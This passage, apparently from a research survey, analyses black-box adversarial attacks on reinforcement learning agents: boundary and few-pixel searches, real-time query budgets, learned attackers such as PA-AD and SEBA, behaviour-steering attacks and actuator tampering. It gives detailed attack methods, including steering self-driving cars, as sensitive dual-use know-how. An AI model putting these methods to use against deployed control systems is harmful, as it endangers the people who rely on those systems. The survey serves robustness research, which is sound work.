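In a hard-label attack, a query returns only the network's final choice, so the attacker first has to find an input where that choice is about to switch. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from a heavily altered input that already produces a different choice. They repeatedly halve the distance between it and the original, keeping the half in which the choice switches, until they reach the boundary. There they try $B$ small random nudges $u_b$ and estimate the gradient's direction as

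$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + h u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the network's choice differs from the original one and $-1$ if it doesn't. Nudges that cross the boundary count towards the average and the others count against it, so the average points across the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary closer to the original, and repeats.

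In the 100-input example, this information is nearly as good as scores. After about 11 halvings, the attacker would be close enough to the boundary that nudging one input by 0.01 would either flip the action or not, depending on the sign of that input's weight. One query per input then gives all 100 signs. But real boundaries curve, so an estimate is reliable only nearby, and the nudges have to shrink as the number of inputs grows. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues on ImageNet, three earlier hard-label attacks averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries. Chen and colleagues found that their method needed significantly fewer queries than the one that used the most, but they didn't test it on agents.

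Agents that sample each action from a probability distribution are harder still to attack, because the same input can produce different actions. When Kos and Song mapped how a Pong agent's action changed around a single frame, they sampled the agent seven times at each point and recorded the most common action. A hard-label attacker would have to repeat queries similarly. The map was fragmented, with small patches of different actions close together, so an attacker may find a boundary easily but have trouble following it.

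### Changing a few pixels

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) attacked Atari agents by searching for a handful of pixels to change. For each pixel, the attacker must find two coordinates and a new brightness, so a one-pixel attack has three unknowns instead of 28,224. The attack alters only a small area, but each chosen pixel may change a lot because its new brightness can be anything from black to white.

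Qu and colleagues assumed access to the agent's action probabilities, or to its action values, which they converted into probabilities. If $o$ is the agent's original action and $\pi_j$ is the probability of action $j$ after the change, the search tries to maximise

$$D = \max_{j \neq o} \pi_j - \pi_o$$

For an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, a positive $D$ means the action has changed. The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 10 candidate perturbations, keeps the best two, and combines and randomly alters candidates to make the next generation. It stops when $D$ becomes positive or after 400 evaluations.

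The researchers tested attacks that changed one to ten pixels in six games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider), against agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. They attacked only when the agent was more certain of its action than average. In Breakout, changing one pixel cut the return of all four agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's return from 10,000 to 0. Changing four pixels was enough to defeat the agents almost completely in most games.

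Changing one pixel only in the frames where the agent was most certain reduced the Breakout DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7. The attack changed an average of six frames, about 1% of the total. A Breakout player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six attacked frames is roughly one per life. A similar attack would probably need more frames in a game where the agent can recover from a mistake.

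Qu and colleagues didn't report how changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels would affect the return, but their tests of different starting points suggest that the search matters. On many of the frames they sampled, a search that began with random candidates took a long time to change the agent's action or never did. Adding the solution from the previous attacked frame to the starting candidates made the search much faster, and sometimes that solution worked immediately.

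### Can the search finish in time?

Atari games run at 60 frames a second and agents usually choose an action every fourth frame, so they make 15 decisions a second, or one every 67 milliseconds. The table shows how many queries per second an attacker would need to compute a new perturbation for every decision. The classifier figures are averages on ImageNet, where images are larger than Atari frames.

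| Method | Output it needs | Queries per perturbation | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, four Atari frames | Scores | 56,448 | 846,720 |
| Full gradient, newest frame only | Scores | 14,112 | 211,680 |
| Sampled gradient, 10 rounds (TORCS) | Scores | About 1,230 | About 18,500 |
| Genetic search, a few pixels (Atari) | Scores | Up to 400 | Up to 6,000 |
| SimBA (classifier) | Scores | 1,665 | About 25,000 |
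| Square Attack (classifiers) | Scores | 31 to 197 | 465 to 2,955 |
| Earlier hard-label attacks (classifier) | Final choice | 30,000 to 123,407 | 450,000 to 1.85 million |

Timings in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) help to show which of these rates are realistic. They imply that a DQN agent for Pong took about 0.4 milliseconds to respond and a PPO agent about 1 millisecond. At those speeds, 400 queries in sequence would take about 150 milliseconds for the DQN agent and 400 milliseconds for the PPO agent, well over the 67 milliseconds available. But a genetic search can submit a whole generation at once. If a batch of ten took no longer than a single query, the search could finish in about 20 milliseconds on the DQN agent.

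The bigger problem is finding an agent to query. An agent in use acts on every input it receives, so each trial input is already an attack, and the situation changes before the attacker can try another. Tekgul and Marchal object to iterative attacks because these attacks require showing the agent many versions of the same moment. The attacker therefore needs a second copy of the agent that returns scores without acting on them, such as one inside a product the attacker has bought.

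An online service might also provide such a copy, but it could limit the number of queries. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, which would be two per decision for an Atari agent. A service could also detect and block many nearly identical queries. Fan and colleagues instead search on their own surrogate at every control step, so the agent receives no trial inputs.

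Attackers can reduce the work by attacking only at chosen moments or by reusing perturbations. Most of the evidence for these shortcuts comes from attacks that used the agent's weights:

| Work | Shortcut | What computing the perturbation required |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Chosen moments | Weights |
| Kos and Song | Chosen moments; reuse over ten frames | Weights |
| Tekgul and Marchal | One perturbation for all episodes | Weights |
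| Qu and colleagues | Chosen moments; starting from the last solution | Scores |
| Xiao and colleagues | One perturbation for the rest of an episode | Weights in one version, scores in the others |

### Attacking at chosen moments

Attacking only at chosen moments reduces the total number of queries but not the speed at which the attacker has to make them. If an attacker perturbs only a quarter of the steps, as Lin and colleagues did, a search of 400 queries per attacked step averages 1,500 queries a second instead of 6,000. The attacker would still have to fit all 400 queries into 67 milliseconds at each attacked step. Critical moments also tend to come in runs, for example while the ball approaches the paddle in Pong, so the attacker may have little time to prepare between them.

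Lin and colleagues didn't face this limit, because they attacked agents in simulated games and had access to the agents' weights. They computed each perturbation with the Carlini-Wagner method, an optimisation that Xiao and colleagues classify as too slow for real-time use even with the weights. Lin and colleagues' rule for choosing when to attack is easier to reuse, because it needs only the agent's action scores. Qu and colleagues chose when to attack in a similar way, using only the scores.

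Kos and Song's rule needs an estimate of future reward. A DQN agent's highest action value is such an estimate, so an attacker who sees the action values already has it. The A3C agent in their experiments computes the estimate separately, so an attacker can't read it from the action probabilities.

### Reusing one perturbation

Reuse solves more of the time problem because the attacker can prepare a perturbation before it is needed. Kos and Song found that their perturbations still worked when recomputed only every tenth frame. If each frame is one decision, an attacker doing the same would need 600 queries a second instead of 6,000, and would have two-thirds of a second for each search. Kos and Song tested this on only one game, with FGSM, so it is uncertain whether a perturbation of a few pixels would last as long, especially since the ball in Pong moves a long way in ten decisions.

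Xiao and colleagues tested reusing a perturbation in an attack that needs only queries. They estimated the gradient on some of the first $k$ frames of an episode, averaged the estimates, and applied the resulting perturbation to every later frame. Using the 20% of these frames with the most variation between action values worked better than using the 20% with the least. In TORCS, $k = 60$ worked reasonably well. This requires estimating the gradient on 12 frames, which takes 169,344 queries by the full method or about 15,000 with 10 rounds of sampling. In Pong, $k = 10$ was enough for a strong attack, while Enduro, a racing game, required about 160.

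Xiao and colleagues class these attacks as real-time because adding a finished perturbation takes almost no work. But Tekgul and Marchal found that computing the perturbation took 5.3 seconds for a DQN agent playing Pong, using the version of the attack that uses the weights. The attacker would have to pause the game or let about 80 decisions pass before the attack could begin.

Tekgul and Marchal instead computed the perturbation before the episode. They recorded one episode, copied the agent's weights, and kept the observations where the choice of action mattered most. They then went through these observations to build a single perturbation. Whenever it failed to change the agent's action, they added the smallest change that would. They stopped when the perturbation changed the action on 95% of the observations or when they reached a limit on the number of passes. For the Pong DQN agent,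 this took about 36 seconds, or 138 seconds for a version that adds the same pattern to each of the four frames. Adding the finished perturbation during play took 0.027 milliseconds.

With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, the first version reduced this agent's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it reduced a DQN agent's score from 34 to 2.1, while FGSM recomputed at every step reduced it to 0. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the agents, so the perturbation's pattern mattered. Schott and colleagues likewise describe universal perturbations as less effective than ones made for each observation, but say they require very little computation to use.

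The version with one repeated pattern also avoids the need to alter frames in the agent's memory. An agent that receives four frames at a time keeps the previous three in memory, where an attacker who controls only the camera can't change them. FGSM computes a perturbation for all four frames at once, so an attacker using it would have to rewrite the stored frames. A repeated pattern is already on them.

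All of Tekgul and Marchal's attacks needed the agent's weights, but an attacker with a second copy of the agent might get a similar result from queries. One of their attacks, an extension of Xiao's, averages gradients over a recorded episode and applies the result to later episodes. It also reduced the Pong agent's score to −21. An attacker could estimate the same average by querying the copy before the game. At 0.4 milliseconds per query, estimating the full gradient for each of 12 frames would take a little over a minute. Neither team tested this combination of averaging and queries.

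## What changes when the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning?

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can plan ahead, giving up some damage now to do more later. It trains a network against the agent to turn each observation into a perturbation. Once trained, it needs no gradients or trial queries, so it can keep up with the agent in real time. The training is long, and the attacker usually needs to see the agent's rewards during it. On simulated robots that read a short list of sensor values, learned attackers did far more damage than transfer attacks. Against agents that read images, the first learned attackers mostly failed, and the later ones that succeed have extra help in finding the right perturbation.

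### The attacker's decision problem

A trained agent with fixed weights responds to each observation by a fixed rule, so an attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like the ball in Pong. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) showed that the agent and its environment together form a Markov decision process (MDP) for the attacker. An MDP is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

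The attacker's action in this MDP is the altered observation. Russo and Proutiere assume that an observation shows the whole state, so $s$ can stand for both, and $\tilde s$ for the altered version that the agent receives. If $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the attacker faces the probabilities

$$\bar P(s' \mid s,\tilde s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

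The agent chooses its action from the altered observation $\tilde s$, but the environment responds from the true state $s$. An attacker who wants the lowest possible return receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed:

$$\bar r(s,\tilde s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\,r(s,a)$$

An attacker can pursue a different goal by changing only the reward. For example, an attacker who wants a machine to waste energy could use the machine's energy consumption as the reward.

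In Russo and Proutiere's white-box case, the attacker knows the policy, the environment and the rewards, so it can calculate the best attack. In their black-box case, the attacker knows none of these and learns by trial and error, observing only what it needs to work out its own reward. To minimise the agent's return, for example, the attacker has to observe the states and the agent's rewards.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds on a similar framework, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang and several co-authors published in 2020. In this framework, if the agent is fixed and reacts only to the current observation, the best policy in the attacker's MDP is provably the most damaging attack the budget allows. The proof enforces the budget by heavily penalizing any observation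 outside the permitted range. In practice, the attacker's network outputs a change to the observation, and the program clips it to the budget. The guarantee covers an exact solution of the MDP, but a trained network only approximates one. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their attack.

### Why it can pay to wait

Suppose an episode has two steps, and an unattacked agent receives a reward of 2 at each, for a return of 4. If the attacker changes the first action, the agent receives 0 but ends up in a safe state, where it receives 2 whatever the attacker does, for a return of 2. If the attacker leaves the first action alone, the agent receives 2 and reaches a dangerous state, where changing its action gives it a reward of −10, for a return of −8.

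An attacker that does as much damage as it can at each step will strike at once, because 0 is less than 2, and will miss the larger loss. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attackers myopic, and most gradient attacks on agents are of this type. A learned attacker finds the better plan by working backwards. With practice it discovers that the dangerous state is worth +10 to it and the safe state −2. Without discounting, its two options at the first step are then worth

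$$Q(\text{attack}) = 0 - 2 = -2, \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = -2 + 10 = 8$$

It therefore waits. It would strike at once only if its discount factor were below 1/6.

A rule that attacks only when a wrong action would lose the agent a lot of reward, like the one Lin and colleagues used, could also get this example right. But such rules rely on the agent's estimates of future reward, which don't account for later attacks. The rules therefore can't identify a change that does no immediate harm but leads the agent to a place where a second change does great harm.

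Zhang and colleagues also showed that an attack of this kind doesn't depend on a flaw in a neural network. They built a small grid with a target and several traps, and gave the agent a policy stored as a table. The attacker could shift the position that the agent saw by one cell. This can mislead even an agent that has learned the grid well, because the right move in one cell can be wrong in the next. Without interference the agent went straight to the target, but under the learned attack it repeatedly walked into a trap.

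### Learned attackers on simulated robots

Russo and Proutiere trained attackers with DDPG, an algorithm for problems with continuous actions, and compared them with a gradient attack that pushes the agent towards the action it rates worst. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to escape from a valley, the learned attack cut a DQN agent's discounted return by 49.9% and the gradient attack cut it by 14.5%. In Cartpole, the losses were 16.5% and 6.3%. In LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, the learned attack cut the return by 17.9% and the gradient attack caused no loss. Only the gradient attack had access to the agent's network, so in these small tasks planning ahead helped the attacker more than knowing the weights did.

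Zhang and colleagues trained attackers with PPO against agents controlling four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table shows the agents' average returns. The transfer attack is Inkawhich's and uses an imitator trained on 100 recorded episodes.

| Robot | Inputs | No attack | Random noise | Transfer from an imitator | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 636 |
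| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | −872 |

The negative returns mean that the Ant and HalfCheetah agents moved in the wrong direction, whereas earlier attacks had at most made them stop. The table also adds to the evidence on transfer. The imitator's perturbations did far more damage than random noise on HalfCheetah, only slightly more on Walker2d, and slightly less on Hopper. Noise did the least harm to Ant, which has the most inputs. This is consistent with the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, but the budgets and the robots also differ.

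For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 attackers with different settings, and the last column shows the result for the one that did the most damage. This is a sensible way to test how badly an agent can fail, and it suited their aim of finding strong attackers to train agents against. A single attacker trained without this search would probably do less damage.

### Why images are harder

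At each step, the attacker chooses 111 numbers when attacking the Ant agent and up to 28,224 when attacking an Atari agent. It learns by trying different perturbations and comparing the rewards. Random changes to so many pixels mostly cancel out, so nearly every perturbation it tries against an Atari agent leads to the same action and reward, leaving it almost nothing to learn from.

Sun and colleagues tested Zhang's method on Atari agents and found that it barely worked. With a budget of 0.0002, a DQN agent for Pong scored 20 under the learned attack and 21 under random noise. In RoadRunner, with a budget of 0.0005, the DQN agent scored 43,615 under the attack and 44,725 under noise.

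Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem in Pong by describing the screen with four numbers, two for the position of the ball and one for the height of each paddle. Their attacker could change one of the four by one pixel, so it had at most eight changes to choose from. The agent won by the maximum score before the attack, but lost by nearly the maximum once the attacker had trained for 500 episodes. However, someone has to work out such a description for each task and then redraw the image to match the altered numbers. Sun and colleagues object that this takes expert knowledge that may be hard to obtain, while Russo and Proutiere think a serious attacker would very likely do the work.

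Russo and Proutiere also derived an equation that helps to explain the difficulty. If $\chi$ is the attacker's policy and the agent always takes its top-ranked action $\pi(\tilde s)$, then

$$Q^{\chi}(s,\tilde s) = -\,Q^{\pi\circ\chi}\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)$$

The left side is the value to the attacker of showing the agent $\tilde s$. The right side is the negative of the agent's value for the action it takes in response, given that the attack continues. Two perturbations that produce the same action therefore have the same value to the attacker. The attacker has to work out which action would do the most harm in the long run, and then find a perturbation that produces it. In Pong, the first task means comparing six joystick moves, which the attacker can learn to do fairly quickly from rewards. The second means searching over changes to thousands of pixels, and the agent's gradient helps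 with that search.

Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, handles the two tasks separately. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, picks the action the agent should take, or the direction in which its action probabilities should move. An "actor" then uses the agent's network to compute a perturbation that pushes the agent as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that the best director, paired with an exact actor, gives the most damaging attack possible. With the same budgets and number of training steps as Zhang's attacker, PA-AD reduced the DQN agent's score to −21 in Pong and to 0 in RoadRunner.

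PA-AD needs the agent's weights, so it isn't a black-box attack, but comparing it with Zhang's attacker, which works without them, shows how much the weights help. The difference is small on robots with few inputs. PA-AD lowered the agent's score on Walker2d to 804, compared with 1,086 for Zhang's attacker, but did less damage than Zhang's on HalfCheetah. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, PA-AD lowered the score to −2,580 and Zhang's attacker to −872. On Atari images, the attacker without the weights had almost no effect.

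### Adding a generator

Two later methods are designed to compensate for the missing gradient on images. Both use ideas from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, mistakes for real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.

*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) describes an attacker called advRL-GAN. One network compresses the observation into a list of features and adds a learned change to them. A generator then turns the result back into an image, which the agent receives in place of the real one. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the attacker updates its network with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Additional training terms favour small changes and normally distributed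 features, and steer the agent towards the action it ranks lowest for the clean image.

This last term means that the attacker needs more than the agent's chosen action, because it has to know which action the agent likes least. In a game with two actions that follows from the choice, but with six it requires the scores or at least a ranking. Yu and Sun trained the attack for 800,000 steps against A3C agents and compared it with attacks computed on the agent's own weights and on substitutes with a different network design:

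| Game | No attack | FGSM with the agent's weights | Best transfer attack | advRL-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 18.9 | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Pong | 20.6 | −21.0 | 19.5 | −12.1 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 440 | 1,890 | 1,767 |

The improvement over transfer is large only in Pong, where none of the transfer attacks did any real damage. The paper's own tests also raise doubts about how much of this success came from reinforcement learning. When Yu and Sun removed the term for the lowest-ranked action, the Pong score rose by 32.6 points, back to the level of an agent under no attack, so the attacker evidently learned nothing from the reward signal alone. In Breakout the same change weakened the attack by only 27.6 points, and it still worked. Yu and Sun didn't test the attack without the reinforcement learning stage or compare it with random noise. They describe it as the first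 attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent to use reinforcement learning, but Russo and Proutiere had released theirs in July 2019.

### How SEBA works

*SEBA* (November 2025) attacks agents that control simulated robots from camera images. These agents output a list of continuous motor commands, so they have no lowest-ranked action for an attacker to target. The attacker can submit images and see the agent's actions and rewards, and trains four networks: a shadow Q model, a generator, a discriminator and a world model.

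The shadow Q model estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on while the attack continues. It learns from records of altered images $\tilde s_t$, the agent's actions $a_t$ and the rewards $r_t$, by minimising

$$\tfrac12\Big(Q(\tilde s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[Q(\tilde s_{t+1},a)\big]\Big)^2$$

where the agent itself supplies the next action $a$. This makes the estimate at each step agree with the reward just received plus the estimate at the next step. Because the attacker owns this network, it can compute gradients through it.

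The generator turns a clean image into a perturbation, clipped to the budget. It trains to minimise

$$-\log D(\tilde s) + \lambda\,Q(\tilde s,a)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is clean. The first term rewards images that look untouched, and the second rewards images that the shadow model associates with a low return. Training alternates between the two, with 5,000 steps for the shadow model while the generator stays fixed and then 5,000 for the generator, repeated 20 times.

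It isn't obvious that the second term should help, because a perturbation harms the agent only by changing its action, and the generator's update holds the action fixed while measuring how the estimate changes with the image. The term probably helps because the shadow model receives the altered image instead of the true one. If certain alterations lead to bad actions and low rewards, the model can learn to associate those alterations with a low return. One of the paper's tests fits this explanation. Training the shadow model on clean images weakened the attack on all five robot tasks and raised the return on Walker Walk from 36 to 118.

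The world model reduces how much the attacker must practice in the real environment. It compresses images into short codes, predicts the next codes and the reward from past codes and actions, and generates the predicted image, which the agent can respond to as it would to a real one. *SEBA* adds four imagined steps to each real one, so the attacker takes 160,000 steps in the environment but queries the agent 800,000 times. Without the world model, the attack did about the same damage but needed 800,000 real steps. Removing the discriminator also had little effect on the damage, but it made the altered images easier to tell from clean ones, according to a standard measure of image similarity.

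### How strong is SEBA?

The table gives the agents' average returns on the five robot tasks when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. MAD is a gradient attack designed to change the agent's action as much as possible.

| Task | No attack | PGD (has weights) | MAD (has weights) | SimBA | Zhang's learned attacker | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 52 | 272 | 1.6 |
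| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 69 | 631 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 39 | 33 | 326 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 2.7 | 593 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 332 | 1.3 |

SEBA did the most damage on every task, though its lead over MAD on Hopper Stand was negligible. Zhang's attacker, which the researchers adapted to images by giving it SEBA's generator design, used 4 million environment steps and 4 million agent queries. SEBA used a twenty-fifth of the steps and a fifth of the queries. It also needs no queries during the attack, while SimBA needed 400 per step.

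SimBA did more damage than PGD on four of the five tasks, even though it can't compute gradients. PGD should have had a clear advantage if both attacks had been optimizing the same loss, so its loss was probably a poor choice. The usual loss, which pushes the output away from the top-ranked action, has no direct equivalent for continuous motor commands, and the main text doesn't state which loss was used instead. A perturbation can raise a badly chosen loss a great deal while reducing the agent's reward only a little.

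The MAD column supports this reading. MAD also uses the agent's gradients, and it did more damage than PGD on all five tasks. SEBA's advantage over PGD therefore doesn't show that an attacker can give up gradients without losing effectiveness. MAD is the fairer comparison, and SEBA still beats it by a wide margin on four tasks. But MAD doesn't plan ahead, and PA-AD, which does, did less damage than MAD on all five. Given PA-AD's results elsewhere, the adapted version may not have been working properly.

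No test used random noise, but the results for Square Attack partly fill the gap. Square Attack alters images by the full budget, yet it left the Reacher Hard agent's return unchanged at 871. That agent doesn't fail on every unfamiliar input, so SEBA must have found something specific.

SEBA did less well on Atari games. It brought the score down from 21 to 3 in Pong, from 34 to 10 in Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. PA-AD, which had access to the agent's weights, brought the scores down to −21, 6 and 443. Zhang's attacker again did little, leaving the agent with 18 points in Pong. The paper names the agent as PPO in the description of the set-up but as Rainbow with the results, so it is unclear which one the researchers attacked.

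The gradient attacks in the Atari tests also look weak. MAD left the Pong agent with 15 points at a budget of 8/255. In Sun's experiments, a simpler gradient attack reduced a DQN Pong agent's score to −10 with a budget about 150 times smaller. The agents differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that SEBA's lead over gradient attacks in Atari is weak evidence of what an attacker with access to the agent's weights could do.

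### Steering the agent

An attacker may want to steer an agent rather than make it fail. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of someone who makes self-driving cars slow down at a particular crossing to cause congestion, or sends them past a particular shop. The cars might lose almost no reward. SEBA can do a simple version of this by keeping one motor command within a chosen range, though that is far less than controlling a whole behaviour, such as driving to the shop. In tests with narrow ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, SEBA kept the command within the range in 91% to 99% of cases, compared with 37% to 77% for PGD.

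The Behavior Imitation Attack, by Yamabe and colleagues, aims at whole behaviours. The attacker first records demonstrations of what the agent should do, for example by performing the behaviour several times. A discriminator then learns to distinguish the demonstrations from what the agent does under attack. If $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair of state and action came from the attacked agent, the attacker's reward is

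$$-\log D(s,a)$$

This reward is high when the agent's behaviour looks like a demonstration. The problem is otherwise unchanged, with the agent as part of the environment, so the attacker can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Yamabe and colleagues proved that the best policy in this problem is also the attack that brings the agent closest to the demonstrated behaviour, for a broad class of measures of the difference between two behaviours.

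The attacker doesn't need the agent's rewards, and in one version of the attack it doesn't need the agent's actions either. In that version, the discriminator compares pairs of successive states, since the second state usually reflects the agent's action. Yamabe and colleagues call this the "no-box" setting and report that the attack remained competitive in it with methods that use the agent's weights. The no-box attacker still reads and alters every observation, and it practises on the agent in the environment.

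*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces demonstrations with preferences. A judge compares pairs of short recordings and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model learns to predict these judgments, and an "intention policy" learns the behaviour by maximising the predicted reward. The attacker then trains to make the agent's action probabilities match those of the intention policy, with more weight on the states that matter most. In the experiments, the judge was a program that always answered correctly, and it compared 1,000 to 9,000 pairs per task.

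RAT is a white-box attack, although it doesn't need the agent's rewards. Bai and colleagues train the attacker by computing how a change in the perturbation would change the agent's action probabilities, which requires the gradient of the agent's network. Yamabe and colleagues also class RAT as white-box.

The experiments are still informative about black-box attacks, because Bai and colleagues used Zhang's attacker for comparison. They attacked agents controlling a robot arm on eight tasks involving doors, windows, drawers and taps. In one set of tests, the attacker had to make the arm move objects to the wrong place. In the other, it had to make the agent do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

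| Attack | Needs the agent's weights | Wrong place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | 0% | 1% |
| Zhang's attacker, reward learned from preferences | No | 13% | 14% |
| Zhang's attacker, true reward for the behaviour | No | 63% | 24% |
| PA-AD, true reward for the behaviour | Yes | 1% | 23% |
| RAT | Yes | 85% | 91% |

Without access to the weights, an attacker given an exact reward for the desired behaviour succeeded in most of the first tests but only about a quarter of the second. Its success rate ranged from 11% for unlocking a door to 100% for opening a drawer. RAT's main advantage seems to come from the intention policy, which shows the attacker what the desired behaviour looks like in each state. When Bai and colleagues removed it, success at opening a drawer fell from 99% to 22%. The Behavior Imitation Attack gets similar guidance from demonstrations without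 needing the weights, so it would be useful to compare it directly with RAT on these tasks.

### Practising on the agent

Nearly all these methods assume that the attacker can practise on the agent for a long time before the real attack:

| Method | What the attacker uses | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere | States and rewards | About 500 episodes in Pong |
| Zhang and colleagues | Observations and rewards | 100 to 200 attackers trained per agent |
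| Yu and Sun | Observations, rewards and the agent's lowest-ranked action | 800,000 steps |
| SEBA | Observations, actions and rewards | 160,000 steps and 800,000 queries (robots); half as many (Atari) |
| Behavior Imitation Attack | Observations, demonstrations and, in one version, actions | Repeated episodes with the agent |
| RAT | The agent's weights and preference labels | Repeated episodes with the agent |

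This practice takes little time in a simulator. At 15 decisions a second, SEBA's 80,000 steps in an Atari game amount to an hour and a half of play, and the 2 million steps of Zhang's attacker to 37 hours. On a real car or drone, the same practice would involve hundreds of failures, which the owner would almost certainly notice, so the attacker would need a good simulator of the task as well as the private copy of the agent that query attacks require. The practice may also lose some of its value if the owner retrains the agent, because that changes the attacker's decision problem.

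The need for rewards is less of an obstacle, because an attacker can often construct a reward from what is visible, such as the score in Pong or a car's distance from the centre of its lane. This is harder when the reward depends on something hidden, such as whether the user of a recommendation system is satisfied.

An attacker without a copy of the agent might train on a substitute. Russo and Proutiere trained each attacker on one agent, then tested it on three agents for the same task, including the one used in training. In Cartpole, the average loss across the three was 16.8%, about the same as the 16.5% on the training agent. In MountainCar, the loss fell from 49.9% on the training agent to an average of 28.5% across the three. That implies a loss of about 18% on the two unfamiliar agents, only a little more than the gradient attack achieved with access to the agents' networks. Both tasks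 are small, with few inputs, and all three agents were trained by the same method.

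## Can an attacker change the agent's actions instead of its observations?

An attacker who can alter an agent's commands before they reach the motors can make a simulated robot fail, or push it towards a place the attacker chooses, without access to the agent's weights. The agent still observes its true situation and can correct for the interference, so the damage depends heavily on how far the attacker can alter each command. Black-box attacks of this kind are rare, and most of them take place during the agent's training.

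### What an altered command can do

In a robot or a car, an action attack changes the numbers that the policy sends to motors, brakes or valves, for example by tampering with the cable or network between the controller and the motor. If the agent chooses $a_t$, the motor receives

$$\hat a_t = a_t + \delta_t, \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

An attacker can change the agent's actions and leave its observations accurate, which engineers call an actuator attack. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained agent sees where the last perturbation took it and may cancel the effect with its next action. They therefore expect an agent to be harder to steer through its actions than through its observations.

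The budget also limits the harm from an action attack more directly than the harm from an observation attack. Suppose a steering command runs from −1 to 1 and the agent chooses 0.5. With a budget of 0.2, an action attacker can change the command to anything from 0.3 to 0.7. An observation attacker who makes the car appear to be on the wrong side of the road might get the agent to choose −1. But if an action attacker's budget covers the whole range, the attacker can set the steering to any value, regardless of what the agent chooses.

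A smooth policy, which changes its action only slightly when the observation changes slightly, limits what an observation attacker can do at each step. It gives no such protection against an action attack, because the perturbation enters after the policy has made its choice. It may even make things worse. Suppose a car is a distance $e_t$ from the centre of its lane, the agent corrects a share $k$ of that distance at each step, and the attacker adds a constant push $b$:

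$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b$$

The agent's distance from the centre settles at $b/k$, where $b$ is the push at each step and $k$ is the fraction of the distance the agent corrects at each step. With a push of 0.1, an agent that corrects half the distance ends up 0.2 from the centre, while one that corrects a tenth ends up 1.0 away.

Lee's team found something similar when they attacked 20 agents trained for Car-Goal, in which a small wheeled robot drives to a target. The agents that most often sent commands at the limits of the range were the hardest to attack. Russo and Proutiere had found the opposite for observation attacks, which smooth policies resist better. Constantly switching between full power in opposite directions also wears out a machine's parts, so it isn't an attractive defence.

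### Spending a budget over time

Action attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents began with white-box methods. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) introduced a myopic attack and a look-ahead attack. The myopic attack perturbs the action at each step, by at most a fixed size $b$, to try to reduce the expected reward as much as possible. The attacker doesn't have the reward function, so it follows the gradient of the agent's network towards actions that the agent rates as poor.

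The look-ahead attack has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps and can spend it unevenly. It needs copies of both the agent and the environment, and works as follows:

1. Simulate the next $H$ steps and compute a perturbation for each one from the agent's gradients.
2. Scale the perturbations so that together they fit the budget.
3. Apply only the perturbation for the current step to the real agent.
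4. Subtract its size from the budget, shorten the window by one step, and plan again from the real state.

When the window ends, the attacker starts another with a full budget. Replanning keeps errors in the simulation from building up.

The researchers compared two ways of keeping the attack within its budget. An $L_1$ cap concentrates the attack on a few steps, while an $L_2$ cap spreads it more widely. Spreading it did more damage because the agent could recover between isolated attacks. In LunarLander, for instance, a brief attack might switch off the main engine, but the agent could often restart it in time to avoid a crash.

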